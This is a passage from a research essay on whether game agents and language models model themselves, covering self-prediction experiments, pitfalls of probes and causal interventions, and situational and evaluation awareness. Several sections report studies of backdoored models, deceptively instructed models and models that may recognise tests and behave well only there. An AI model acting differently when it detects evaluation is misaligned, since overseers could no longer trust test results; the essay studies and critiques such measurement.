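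*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) suggests this arguably describes human planning too, since people make plans without knowing which strategy they will follow. The self-tag comes from the design, because only the agent's own actions update ω. Catt and colleagues also see a safety advantage in keeping the agent's self-model separate, since people could analyse it on its own.

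They proved that Self-AIXI's expected performance approaches AIXI's if Self-AIXI's list of policies includes the one it actually follows and a further technical condition holds. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, consider these assumptions ad hoc and derive a near-optimality result without them. In experiments with simplified versions that a computer can run, Self-AIXI beat AIXI in three environments and matched it in two.

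An agent can also perform well without a model of its own policy, so good performance is not evidence that it represents that policy. Kim and Lee designed another theoretical agent, AIQI, that keeps no list of policies or environments. It predicts how much reward it will collect after each possible action and usually takes the action with the best prediction, but sometimes acts at random. They proved that, under suitable conditions, it also comes arbitrarily close to optimal behaviour. Its predictions depend on how it will act later, but like a value estimate, they condense that behaviour into a forecast of reward.

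Self-AIXI still treats itself as separate from the world. It keeps separate weights for policies and environments, so learning about itself doesn't change its beliefs about anything else. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) removes that separation. Its agents form beliefs about "universes" that include the agent, and predict their own actions along with what they will observe.

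This matters in the prisoner's dilemma, where each of two players gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. An agent facing its exact copy can treat its own choice to cooperate as evidence that the copy will cooperate too, so its model of its own policy also gives it information about the other player.

### Language models that predict themselves

A language model can answer questions about what it would do, which makes the policy view easier to test. But a correct answer may come from general knowledge. For instance, most capable models would solve an easy sum, so a model can predict that it would too without any information specific to itself.

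Binder and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, tested whether a model relies only on its training examples when it predicts its own behaviour. They trained one model, M1, to predict its own behaviour and a different model, M2, to predict M1's. If M1 relied only on its training examples, it should have no consistent advantage over M2. Every model they tested predicted itself better than other models could predict it (p < 0.01). They also trained each model in a pair to predict the other, because M1 might otherwise have predicted better only because it was more capable.

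The result is good evidence that a model can use information about itself that an outside observer with similar training lacks, but the form of that information is less clear. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (Ward, 2025) reports that Binder and colleagues suggest the model may simulate its own behaviour in the imagined situation. It would then run its policy on a hypothetical input and report a feature of the result. This would meet the demand for predictions about situations the model isn't in without requiring a stored description of the model's habits.

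Another experiment comes closer to such a description. Ward reports that Betley and colleagues (2025) trained language models to make high-risk decisions, using data that never mentioned risk-taking as a trait. The models could then describe this tendency in words. Some could also tell whether they had a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off, even when the trigger was absent.

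A sceptic could object that such training may make words about risk more likely in every context, including when the model describes itself. A useful control is to ask the retrained model about other agents too. If it also starts describing cautious people as reckless, it hasn't learned anything specific about itself.

The evidence on limits has a similar weakness. Ward cites two studies of language models. In Kadavath et al. (2022), models predicted which questions they would answer correctly, and in Yin et al. (2023), they identified unanswerable questions. But unanswerable questions are the same for every model, and obscure ones are hard for most models. To show that a model represents its own limits, researchers would have to test it on questions that it gets wrong and similar models get right, and check whether it predicts those failures better than the other models do. Ward calls the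 overall evidence for AI personhood, which includes self-awareness, "surprisingly inconclusive".

### Networks that experiment on themselves

People learn some of their limits by trying things and failing. Tomaszewski (2026), in *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, gave a neural network a version of this ability. The system disables or replaces some of its own components, measures how its performance changes, and trains a predictor on the results. It then uses the predictor to estimate the effects of changes it hasn't tried.

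Testing pairs of components is important because when two components do the same job, removing either one may do no harm while removing both does serious damage. Across 30 runs, increasing the number of pairs tested from 4 to 56 reduced the system's average error on untested changes from 0.0335 to 0.0148. As a control, Tomaszewski shuffled the records so that each change was matched with the wrong result. The error was then 0.0740, compared with 0.0138 for correctly matched records.

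The predictions also helped the system choose how to reorganise the network. Regret, which measures how far a choice falls short of the best available one, was 0.261 when the system used its predictor and 0.383 when it chose at random. But the full method did not significantly outperform a simpler one that used remembered test results directly. It also did not reliably identify components that matter only in combination, and on a standard image-recognition task it was no more robust than a direct search for repairs.

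A model of what a network's parts contribute could help a system predict how damage would limit it, but the model doesn't predict which key an agent would fetch. The policy view requires predictions of such choices, and even an accurate model of the parts may not include any.

### A test for a game agent

An investigator could test the policy view in the key-and-door game by giving the agent an extra output that predicts its own actions. While the agent is in one room, the investigator would show it a picture of another and ask what it would do there. Some test rooms should be of a kind the agent has never visited, such as rooms with a north door.

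The score should depend mainly on how well the agent's mistakes are predicted. If the agent makes the best move in 90% of rooms, a predictor that always predicts the best move will score 90% without any information about the agent, but it will miss every mistake. Following Binder and colleagues, the investigator should also train an outside network on the same records of the agent's play and see whether the agent predicts its own moves better than that network does.

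Next, the investigator would retrain the agent to fetch the farther key, without retraining the prediction output, and ask the same questions. Predictions that come from running the agent's current policy on an imagined room should change immediately. A separate record of its habits, like Self-AIXI's, should stay out of date until the agent observes some of its new choices. A policy model could produce either pattern. Predictions that never change would suggest that the agent has learned a fixed rule about keys.

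In the last part of the test, the investigator introduces another player with different weaknesses. For example, the agent might overlook north doors, while the other player finds every door but often forgets the key. The investigator then asks what each would do in the same room.

The two players must not share a network. The blog post *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?* describes an experiment in which two agents learned to reach separate goals through three corridors without colliding. A probe on one agent's memory predicted which corridor its partner was heading for, with an F1 score that rose from 0.344, about chance, to 0.903 by the fifth step. But both agents used the same weights, so according to the post, the decoded information might come from this sharing rather than from what one agent had inferred by watching the other.

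| Source of the predictions | The agent's own mistakes in new rooms | After retraining | The other player's mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the best move | Misses them | No change | Misses them |
| The agent's policy, run on imagined rooms | Predicts them | Changes at once | Predicts the agent's own mistakes instead |
| Separate records of each player's habits | Predicts them if the rooms resemble earlier ones | Changes after some new choices | Predicts them after enough observation |

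AlphaZero's search would probably produce the pattern in the second row. Whether that is enough for a self-model depends on whether the policy view also requires a self-tag.

A game agent can't answer the test's questions until someone trains it to, and this training could create the policy model the investigator is looking for. The investigator could reduce this risk by keeping the agent's weights fixed and training only a small prediction output. They could then attach the same kind of output to a second agent and train it to predict the first agent's choices. If this second output predicted them equally well, the information would be coming from the pictures of the rooms and not from anything the first agent represents about itself.

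## Whether the agent uses what the probe reads

Supporters of the state view think an agent has a basic self-model if it acts on its decoded position. This is the first point on which supporters of the other three views disagree with them. A high probe score does not show that the agent acts on its position, and a probe can score well for reasons that have little to do with the agent.

### Three ways to get a high score

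A probe may be able to read a fact from a network only because the input already contains it and the network passes it along. Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, studied two networks, IRIS and DIAMOND, that learn to predict the next frames of the Atari games Breakout and Pong. Zhang scored linear probes by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing the average, and negative for anything worse. For the position of the player's paddle in Breakout, the probes scored 0.9994 on IRIS and 1.0000 on DIAMOND. But a probe on the raw pixels scored 0.9989, so these results are almost no evidence of what the networks had learned. For the ball's horizontal position, by contrast, probes scored 0.85 and 0.81 on the two networks and −1.31 on the pixels.

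The usual remedy, comparing the results with an untrained network, would not have revealed the problem in Zhang's study. The probe scored −1.14 for the paddle on a network with random weights, presumably because those weights scrambled information that was easy to read from the pixels. It is therefore worth training a probe on the input as well.

A flexible probe can also learn to compute the property it is meant to detect. Suppose the layout of the key-and-door game is fixed, and a probe predicts whether the agent is within five steps of the door. If the activations encode only the agent's current square, the probe can memorise which squares are near the door. It can then predict correctly even if the agent never computes whether the door is near.

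In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure how far a probe's accuracy reflects the model's representations rather than the probe's own memorising. They trained a probe to predict parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from a language model's representations. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. The language model cannot have learned these random labels, so a probe can get them right only by memorising them. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real parts of speech minus its accuracy on the random ones.

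| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe gained 0.1 points on the real task, but it was much better at memorising. In the game, an investigator could label the same number of squares "near the door" but choose them at random, then train a second probe on those labels. If both probes did equally well, the activations would distinguish the squares, but there would be no evidence that they represent distance to the door. Belinkov cautions that control tasks suit properties of single words and are harder to extend to other facts, but a room with a fixed set of squares is one of the easier cases.

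Finally, the probe may be reading something else that correlates with the fact. An agent that fetches the key early holds it for the rest of the episode, so a probe for the key could do well by reading how long the episode has lasted. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) illustrates how large such effects can be. A non-linear readout of a model's activations predicted how firmly the model had settled on its next action with a correlation of 0.77, and a baseline that used only length reached 0.64.

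The remedy is to test the probe in held-out conditions, meaning situations absent from its training data where the correlation between the two facts no longer holds. Some episodes could begin with the agent already holding the key, and others could hide the key so well that the search takes hundreds of steps. A probe that reads elapsed time would fail in both. If investigators can't create such situations, they may be able to hold the correlated fact constant. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict which activations from a chain of reasoning will work when copied into another run. Activations from early in the chain work more often, so the paper trains its control probes on labels shuffled only among activations from the same point in the chain. All 50 real probes in the main analysis beat their controls.

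Even a probe that passes all these tests may be reading something the agent doesn't need. Belinkov describes an experiment by Ravichander and colleagues in which a property was useless for the task a network was learning, because it had the same value in every training example. Probes could still predict the property from the network's activations.

### A network with two activations

An invented network makes the problem exact. An agent stands in an empty room of 15 by 15 squares, and the whole of column 8 is the goal. The network has two activations, which copy the figure's column x and row y:

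h₁ = x, h₂ = y

The next layer computes a score s = 8 − h₁. The agent steps east if s is positive and west if it is negative.

A probe with a weight of 0 on h₁ and 1 on h₂ reads the row perfectly. When the figure is in column 5, row 3, the score is 3 and the agent steps east. If an investigator changes h₂ from 3 to 12, the score stays at 3 and the agent still steps east. Changing h₁ from 5 to 11 instead lowers the score to −3, and the agent turns west. Both coordinates are perfectly decodable, but the agent uses only the column. A better probe could not reveal this, because the probe for the row is already right every time.

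*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) compares decoding information that a system may not use to throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. Someone with the right equipment might work out the word from the ripples, but that wouldn't mean the pond represented the word.

The example also shows how an intervention can go wrong. Suppose the investigator trained the probe only on moments when the figure was on the room's diagonal, where x and y are equal. A probe with a weight of ½ on each activation would then read the row perfectly too, and fitting methods that prefer small weights would choose it. To test whether the agent uses its row, the investigator pushes the activations along this probe's direction, say from (5, 5) to (9, 9). The score falls from 3 to −1 and the agent turns round. Only the change in h₁ caused the turn, but the investigator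 could wrongly conclude that the agent uses its row. Testing the probe off the diagonal first would have shown that it misreads the row there.

### What an intervention has to rule out

A causal intervention changes activations on purpose to see whether behaviour changes as expected. The Sokoban experiments did this by adding a probe's weights to the network's memory. Another method, activation patching, replaces some activations with those the network computed for a different input. An investigator can also erase what a linear probe reads. Barez and colleagues give the formula for a yes-or-no fact:

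h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

Here w is the list of the probe's weights, and h̃ is what remains of the activations h. The same formula works in the two-activation network, even though the row is a number rather than a yes-or-no fact. With w = (0, 1), it turns (5, 3) into (5, 0), and the agent still steps east.

A change in behaviour after an edit isn't enough to show that the agent uses what the probe reads, because damage changes behaviour too. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, skipping one part of a single layer changed the model's action in up to 29.2% of cases, although the edit wasn't aimed at any particular action. Investigators should therefore count how often the agent does what the edit was meant to make it do. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) sets a similar standard for networks that predict how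 a situation will develop. An edit must start the intended sequence of predictions, and its effects must be distinguishable from those of no edit, a random edit and an edit aimed at the wrong target.

### Where decoding and use come apart

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found that activations within one network can be easy to decode but have little effect on its output, or the reverse. They trained a 12-layer vision transformer to count from one to ten black shapes in simple images until it made no mistakes. This type of network divides an image into patches and keeps a list of activations for each patch, plus a summary list from which it produces its answer.

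They ran the network on pairs of images, such as one with a square and a rectangle and one with only the square. Then they copied the square's activations from the two-shape run into the one-shape run. In the middle layers, this changed the answer from 1 to 2, even though both images contain the same square and linear probes found only weak information about the count there. In the final layers, probes on the patches with shapes were more than 90% accurate, but copying those patches' activations no longer affected the answer. From the middle layers onward, probes could also decode the count accurately from the summary list, but copying the list changed the answer only near the end of the network. Huang and Chang confirmed the general pattern on 20 pairs of images.

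The study examined one small network, and each mismatch has a possible explanation. A non-linear probe might have found the count in the middle layers. The summary list may have seemed inactive in those layers because, as Huang and Chang suggest, later layers were still writing information from the patches into it and could have overridden the copied values. Even so, the result suggests that researchers who study a game agent at the layer where position is easiest to decode may be studying a layer that no longer affects the action.

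In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar mismatch inside a single probe. They instructed the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer deceptively when asked whether factual statements were true. Their probe still told true statements from false ones, ranking a random true statement above a random false one 98% of the time.

They then used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites the model's activations as a sum of a few features, chosen here from 16,384 learned ones. They ranked the features by how closely each matched the probe's weights, and again by how sensitive the model's answer was to each. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. That is far more than the 0.6 expected by chance, but the probe still relied mostly on features outside the 100 to which the model's answer was most sensitive.

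Removing features confirmed the difference. Removing 16 features that were on both lists flipped the model's answer for 13% of statements, and removing 54 flipped it for 27%. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The probe-only features affected the probe's own output much more than the shared features did.

The contrast was weaker in a stricter test, in which the researchers ranked the features on half of the statements and removed them on the other half. Removing the shared features then flipped 12.2% of answers, and removing the probe-only features flipped 8.5%. Removing everything along the probe's direction flipped 18.1%, so the model uses a good part of what this probe reads. The probe resembles the one trained on the diagonal, which put half its weight on an activation that the agent used and half on one that it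 did not use. The diagonal probe's accuracy and weights don't show which half matters.

### Moving the paddle in a predicted game

Zhang's study is closer to the question of game agents, although IRIS and DIAMOND predict frames and do not choose actions. Zhang shifted the activations in one middle layer of IRIS while it was predicting Breakout:

h′ = h + αŵ

Here ŵ is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, and α is the strength of the push. IRIS represents each frame as 16 symbols, and Zhang measured how much the push changed the probabilities of the next symbol. The correlation between α and the size of the change was 0.97 for the paddle and for both of the ball's coordinates. At α = 40, pushing along the paddle's direction changed the probabilities about 16 times as much as pushing along the ball's.

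Zhang concludes that the network uses these representations. That is probably right, but the correlations are weaker evidence than they appear. A stronger push in almost any direction that affects the network will change its predictions more, and Zhang reports no comparison with random directions. The measure also captures only the size of a change, so it doesn't show whether IRIS predicted a paddle further to the right after a push to the right.

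*From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026), a study of spatial reasoning in language models, provides the more specific kind of evidence. Replacing the activations for one spatial state with those for another shifted the model's outputs towards the path the new state implied. This worked best in layers 14 to 18 and hardly at all in the final layers, much as in the counting network. Removing the most important spatial features reduced accuracy on orientation tasks by 29%, while removing unrelated features had a negligible effect.

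### What a used position doesn't show

Suppose that in the key-and-door game, changing the decoded position from column 5 to column 11 makes the agent walk exactly as it would from column 11, and random edits have no effect. This is the best possible result, and it would show that the agent uses a self-state variable.

We could also fairly say that the agent represents its position. According to Millière and Buckner, mainstream philosophical theories require a representation to carry information about something, influence behaviour in a way that suits the task, and be capable of being wrong. A position variable can meet all three requirements. For instance, if an invisible trap teleports the agent, the agent may act as though it were still on its old square. But a variable that represents a door or a monster can meet the same requirements.

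*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies a network that learned by reinforcement learning to find cheese in mazes, and identifies 11 channels of activations that tracked where the cheese was. Replacing those channels with ones from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else changed the agent's most likely action at a key junction in 40% of 200 mazes, compared with 11% when the replacement came from a maze with the cheese in the same place. Setting just one of 32,768 activations by hand was often enough to redirect the agent. This is good causal evidence that the agent uses these activations, but they track the cheese rather than the agent, so they don't amount to a self-model.

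Simple arithmetic shows why such experiments can't pick out the agent. Suppose an agent decides whether to go east by computing

s = x_coin − x_self

Adding 3 to the agent's represented column has the same effect on s as subtracting 3 from the coin's. So an investigator who sees only that an edit changed the action cannot tell which variable represents the agent's column.

The same holds for teammates and opponents. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) describes agents that first estimate a set of named facts and then choose their actions from those estimates alone. If two of these agents collide, an investigator can check which one was wrong about its teammate's location. The agents necessarily use their estimates, but an estimate of a teammate's position guides an agent's actions in the same way as an estimate of its own position would. Zhang's probes for Pong also included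 the opponent's paddle, not just the player's.

In research on networks that predict moves in the board game Othello, a piece labeled "mine" belongs to the player about to move. *MetaOthello* (2026) edited such networks' activations to change a represented piece from "mine" to "yours" or the reverse, then compared the networks' predictions with the moves that the altered board would allow. Because the networks predict moves for both sides, a piece that is "mine" on one turn is "yours" on the next. So even this label depends on whose turn it is, as in AlphaZero, and doesn't refer to a lasting player that the network controls.

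A test for a self-tag would leave every represented position alone and change only which figure the agent marks as its own. If the tag guides behaviour, the agent should start choosing moves that suit the other figure. Editing the position doesn't test for a policy model either, because the agent can apply its policy to the new position without predicting its own choices. The edit also involves no information about how the agent was trained. A defender of the state view can still call the position a basic self-model, since it is information about the agent's body that guides what the agent does. The experiment doesn't refute that use of the term, but it gives defenders of the other three views no reason to accept it.

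### When a probe or an intervention finds nothing

Negative results are harder to interpret than positive ones. Barez and colleagues warn against concluding from a probe's low accuracy that a property isn't encoded. The probe may be too simple. In one of DIAMOND's later layers, a linear probe for the ball's horizontal position scored −0.27, worse than guessing the average, while a non-linear probe scored 0.91. The investigator may also have probed the wrong layer, or the network may spread the fact over several time steps while the probe reads only one. A weak probe score can be misleading, as in the counting network's middle layers, where patches with little decodable information about the count still changed the answer.

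An intervention that has no effect can mislead in the same way, because networks often store information more than once. Suppose the two-activation network had a third activation, h₃, that also copied the column, and the next layer used whichever of h₁ and h₃ was larger. Setting h₁ to 0 would then change nothing, even though every step the agent takes depends on its column.

Arghal and colleagues ran their language model on a maze and copied in activations from another maze, in which the agent or the goal was on a different square. The two mazes had no best action in common, so the copied information should have changed the model's move. Copying into any one of the three layers they tested never changed the action in 456 runs, but copying into all layers at once always did. This pattern held for both the agent's square and the goal's. In a control where the action should have stayed the same,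 it did in all 144 runs. From the single-layer tests alone, they might have wrongly concluded that the model did not use this information.

Behaviour can provide better evidence that an agent doesn't use a fact. If an agent sets off for the locked door equally often with and without the key, having the key isn't influencing that choice. The agent could still encode whether it has the key, just as the two-activation network encodes a row it never uses.

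## What body-state evidence says about situational awareness

A game agent that tracks its own position and acts on it has some information about its circumstances. The definitions in the AI literature give little support for treating this as a small amount of situational awareness and knowledge of being an AI in a test as a larger amount.

### What the term covers

The most exact definition comes from Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*. They call a model situationally aware if it meets three conditions:

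1. It knows in technical detail how developers train, test and deploy models like it.
2. It can recognise which of these stages it is currently in.
3. It knows that these facts apply to itself.

Berglund and colleagues illustrate the third condition with a story much like Perry's, in which Brad Pitt has amnesia and reads in a newspaper that Brad Pitt must take a daily medicine, but doesn't look for the medicine. Their second condition requires recognition only where it is possible, because no model could tell training from testing if the two were identical.

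Other definitions are looser. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) counts any knowledge of this kind that a system can use, such as the fact that it is a machine learning system running on physical hardware. It also warns against confusing the term with awareness in philosophy or psychology. The survey *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025) draws on Laine and colleagues (2024), among others, for a definition that combines self-knowledge, inferences about one's situation, and action based on both. Laine and colleagues' Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD) has over 13,000 questions in seven categories. Some ask a model which model it is, when its training data ends, or whether it is being tested or deployed. According to Ward, the best models of the time beat chance on questions about themselves but did significantly worse than the human baselines.

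Ward divides self-awareness in AI into four parts. The right-hand column applies them to the key-and-door game.

| Part | In a language model | In the key-and-door agent |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge about itself | Knowing facts about its architecture | Representing that a recurrent network chooses the moves |
| Self-location | Knowing that certain systems should send users updates, and that it is one of them | Representing that it is the network developers are testing |
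| Introspection | Learning about itself from internal information | Predicting which of two keys it would fetch |
| Self-reflection | Evaluating its own goals and changing them | Judging whether to go on fetching keys |

Ward knows of no evaluation of self-reflection in any AI system. Self-location connects a fact to whoever has it, whereas a decoded grid position only places a figure in a room. The name "self-location" is misleading here because it seems to fit a grid position perfectly. A decoded position belongs at most in the first row, as a fact about the agent's body that the agent may not represent as its own.

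### From a tracked body to an aware agent

The inference from body tracking to situational awareness needs at least six premises:

1. The agent's activations encode the position of its body.
2. The agent uses this information when it acts.
3. The agent represents that body as its own.
4. The agent also represents facts about its circumstances outside the game, such as that it is a trained system or that somebody may be testing it.
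5. The agent represents these facts as being about itself.
6. The agent can use them when it acts.

The argument's conclusion is that the agent is partly aware of its situation. Probes support the first premise, and causal interventions can support the second. The third needs evidence of a self-tag, which few experiments have tested for. The conclusion depends mostly on the last three premises, and no result about body states supports them.

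Suppose developers save a game halfway through training and load the same file during the final test. The figure stands on the same square with the same key both times, so its body state is identical, but the agent's situation has changed from training to testing. An agent that perfectly encoded only the file's contents would have no information about which stage it was in. Improving a position probe's accuracy from 60% to 100% wouldn't give the agent that information.

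If awareness comes in degrees, knowing where one's body is may count toward self-awareness in some broad sense. But body tracking isn't a necessary first step toward situational awareness, because language models answer some of Laine and colleagues' questions correctly without having a body to track.

### Ways the gap might close

The missing premises could still become true of some agents, and there are several arguments that they will.

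*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* predicts that models trained on human feedback may use information about themselves because doing so earns more reward on many tasks. Similarly, a robot that often drops heavy boxes would benefit from predicting when it will drop one. An agent whose trainers restart the game when it gets stuck would benefit from predicting restarts, and one rewarded by a person watching through a camera would benefit from modelling that person.

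In each case, however, the agent could earn the reward by learning something simpler about its environment, such as that boxes above a certain weight fall, that the game ends after 300 steps, or that the score rises when a box looks upright from the north. Sufficiently varied tasks might make such shortcuts fail, but someone would have to show that they do in a particular agent's training.

An agent might also gain situational awareness through memory. *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied* (2025) argues that a model can have only very limited situational awareness if it doesn't remember its past actions, environments and tasks. An agent that remembered thousands of episodes might detect that layouts recur, that episodes always have the same maximum length, and that its own choices keep earning more. The last pattern is the most interesting because it is a sign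 of training and concerns the agent itself.

The argument implies only that situational awareness requires memory, not that memory is enough for it. An agent could use all three regularities to predict its next episode without representing that anyone was training it. Designers also commonly clear a game agent's memory between episodes, which leaves no record of earlier episodes in its activations.

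Language models have a more direct route to situational awareness, since they can read about systems like themselves. Berglund and colleagues tested part of this route by fine-tuning models (training them further) on descriptions of seven invented chatbots. In one description, the Pangolin chatbot answers in German, and in another, a company called Latent AI makes Pangolin. They then asked the models how Latent AI's chatbot would answer a question about the weather, without mentioning Pangolin or German. The models failed when each description appeared in only one wording. With 300 paraphrases of each, they succeeded when the prompt named the chatbot and partly succeeded when it named only the company. Larger models did better.

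This makes it plausible that a model could read about a safety test during training and use the information when it takes the test. But the information comes from text, and an agent that has only received pictures of rooms has no text to learn from. The experiment also does not test the third condition in the definition, because the prompt specified that the model should answer as Pangolin, so no model had to work out that it was Pangolin.

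The last argument is the only one that starts from the body. Ward cites the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's claim that animals developed a self-concept as a by-product of distinguishing the effects of their own movements from other changes in their sensory input. Ward also cites a 2023 argument by Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov that language models lack a tight loop between acting and perceiving the results, and that closing it may lead to "enhanced model self-awareness". Even if both claims are right, such a loop would only help an agent distinguish itself from its surroundings. An agent could do this precisely and still have no information about developers, training or tests. It might make better use of such information once it had some, though, because it would already represent something the information could be about.

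### Traces of training in the weights

Facts about an agent's training are especially easy to mistake for facts the agent represents, because training shapes its weights. Suppose an investigator trains 100 agents in rooms that sometimes have a north door and 100 in rooms that never do. A classifier given their weights, or their activations in the same test room, could probably tell the two groups apart. That would show that training affected the groups differently, but not that the agents represent how they were trained.

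A representation, unlike a trace, can be wrong. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) provide an unusually clear case in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*. They fine-tuned the language model Qwen3.5-27B on 164,470 synthetic documents about an invented company, Guild AI, and its X100 models. In most of their tests, they then told the model, in an instruction at the start of the conversation, that it was an X100. If the model accepts this, it has a false belief about where it came from, even though its weights still carry traces of its true history, which includes those documents. An investigator who recovered that history would have learned something the model gets wrong.

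It is hard even to describe how a game agent could be wrong about its own training. If nothing it encounters could mislead it about its training, there is little reason to think it represents its training at all.

### A probe that detects unfamiliar levels

A similar error can occur when the probe reads activations that change from moment to moment. Suppose developers train the key-and-door agent on 1,000 layouts and test it on 1,000 new ones. An investigator then trains a probe to tell the two sets of activations apart, and the probe classifies 95% of held-out examples correctly. The investigator could mistake this accuracy for evidence that the agent registers when somebody is testing it.

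But the network may simply respond differently to new layouts. Suppose one activation, u, is usually low in familiar layouts and high in new ones, and the probe reads only u. The investigator could check for this by including some new layouts during training and some familiar ones after it ends. The table gives the share of levels that the probe would label "test".

| Stage | Familiar layout | New layout |
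|---|---|---|
| Training | 5% | 95% |
| Test | 5% | 95% |

The probe scored 95% in the original experiment because all the layouts in training were familiar and all those in testing were new. Across four groups of equal size, its accuracy is (95 + 5 + 5 + 95)/4 = 50%, the same as guessing.

A causal intervention wouldn't reveal that u tracks new layouts and has been mislabeled as a belief about being in a test. Suppose the agent moves more cautiously in new layouts because its usual routes often fail there. If the investigator raised u in a familiar layout, the agent would become cautious there too. The investigator might measure this change correctly but wrongly report that the agent behaves more carefully when it believes it is in a test.

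### Probes for evaluation awareness

Researchers who study language models face this problem on a larger scale when they study "evaluation awareness", a model's ability to recognise that it is being evaluated. They worry that a model with this ability could behave well only in tests. A probe that separates evaluation prompts from ordinary ones might be detecting a property of the prompts or the model's belief about its own situation. Even if it is detecting a belief, that belief may not affect what the model does.

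The simplest way to test whether a model can recognise an evaluation is to ask it. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) appends up to 20 closed questions to a transcript, one at a time, and has a model judge whether the conversation came from an evaluation or from deployment. The score is the share of "evaluation" answers. This measures how well a model classifies a conversation it is given, but a model could classify every transcript correctly without applying that ability to its own conversation. The questions also mention evaluation, so the answers don't show whether the model had recognised a test before being asked.

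Probes avoid that difficulty. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) built a probe for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct from pairs of short exchanges. Both exchanges in a pair asked whether the model was aware that it was being evaluated, but the answer was "yes" in one and "no" in the other. They used the average difference in activations between the two as the probe's direction, then applied the probe to SAD prompts labelled as testing or deployment.

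The probe's ranking score, the same measure used for the capture-the-flag probes, was 81.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. Random directions scored 51.7%, prompt length 58.4%, and the number of special characters 59.8%. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that the probe relied on a meaningful feature rather than superficial cues.

Those baselines were too weak to support that conclusion. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) trained a classifier only on word counts from the same prompts, and it scored 99.3%. The evaluation prompts are synthetic multiple-choice questions and the deployment prompts are real user requests, so words such as "choices" and "write" distinguish the two. Noël cautions that the comparison is unfair because the classifier was trained on the labels and the probe was not. Still, any direction that responds to multiple-choice questions would do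 well on these prompts.

Noël also found that the results depend heavily on how the investigator words the prompts. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) used the same kind of probe to argue that evaluation awareness grows with model size. Noël built 36 probes for each of four Qwen2.5 models, changing only the sentences that presented a task as an evaluation or as ordinary use. Larger models scored higher with 21 of the 36 wordings and lower with the other 15. The correlation between score and model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, and differences between models explained 0.8% of the variance in the scores.

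Four models of one family are a small sample, although two other families also showed both positive and negative correlations. When Noël reanalysed the 2025 result and corrected for picking the best layer, its correlation fell only from 0.60 to 0.56. The trend may therefore be real for that wording, but it is poor evidence of how aware the models are.

### Separating the test from its format

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, ran almost exactly the check that the unfamiliar-level example requires. The study varied the purpose and format of prompts independently, using activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Standard benchmark questions and ordinary user requests formed the usual contrast. Devbunova also had another model rewrite user requests as benchmark questions, and used opening lines from a dialogue test as conversational evaluation prompts. The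 table gives the share of prompts that each probe labelled "evaluation".

| Prompts | Probe trained on the usual contrast | Probe trained on all four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Conversational test items | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe detected only the benchmark format. Rewriting user requests in an academic tone barely changed its output, so it was responding to the layout, not to formal language.

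Devbunova takes the right-hand column as a sign that a probe can learn the underlying context once format no longer reveals it. But the second probe could have learned to recognise topics instead, because all the deployment prompts, including the rewritten ones, came from one collection of user conversations. When Devbunova applied both probes to 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks, neither labelled any of them as an evaluation. A probe that detected evaluations in general should have identified some of them.

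*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared several measures of evaluation awareness across 37 open models. When models were asked to classify transcripts, their best ranking score was 71.4%, compared with 81.9% for people. On Devbunova's four groups, the best model score was 62.2%. A probe's ranking score stayed at 98% or more on rewritten SAD prompts, even though the rewriting lowered one model's own accuracy from 57.5% to 33.8%.

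The probe result shows that the information was still present when the model's answers failed. Nayan and colleagues take this as evidence of a real internal representation, but the probe may have been detecting the topic. The rewrites were meant to preserve meaning, and a question about AI oversight differs from a request for help with an email however it is phrased. Across the models, the strength of the probe signal also had almost no relation to how well the models classified transcripts (a correlation of −0.11).

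Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found the same disconnection within models. They probed six models with 7 to 49 billion parameters, using directions built from sentences such as "You are talking to an AI evaluator". At the best layer, every model's probe scored above 70% at separating an honesty benchmark from real user prompts. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses to the benchmark contained no sign of evaluation awareness, and the probe scores barely predicted which responses did contain one. In most models, random directions predicted this about as well.

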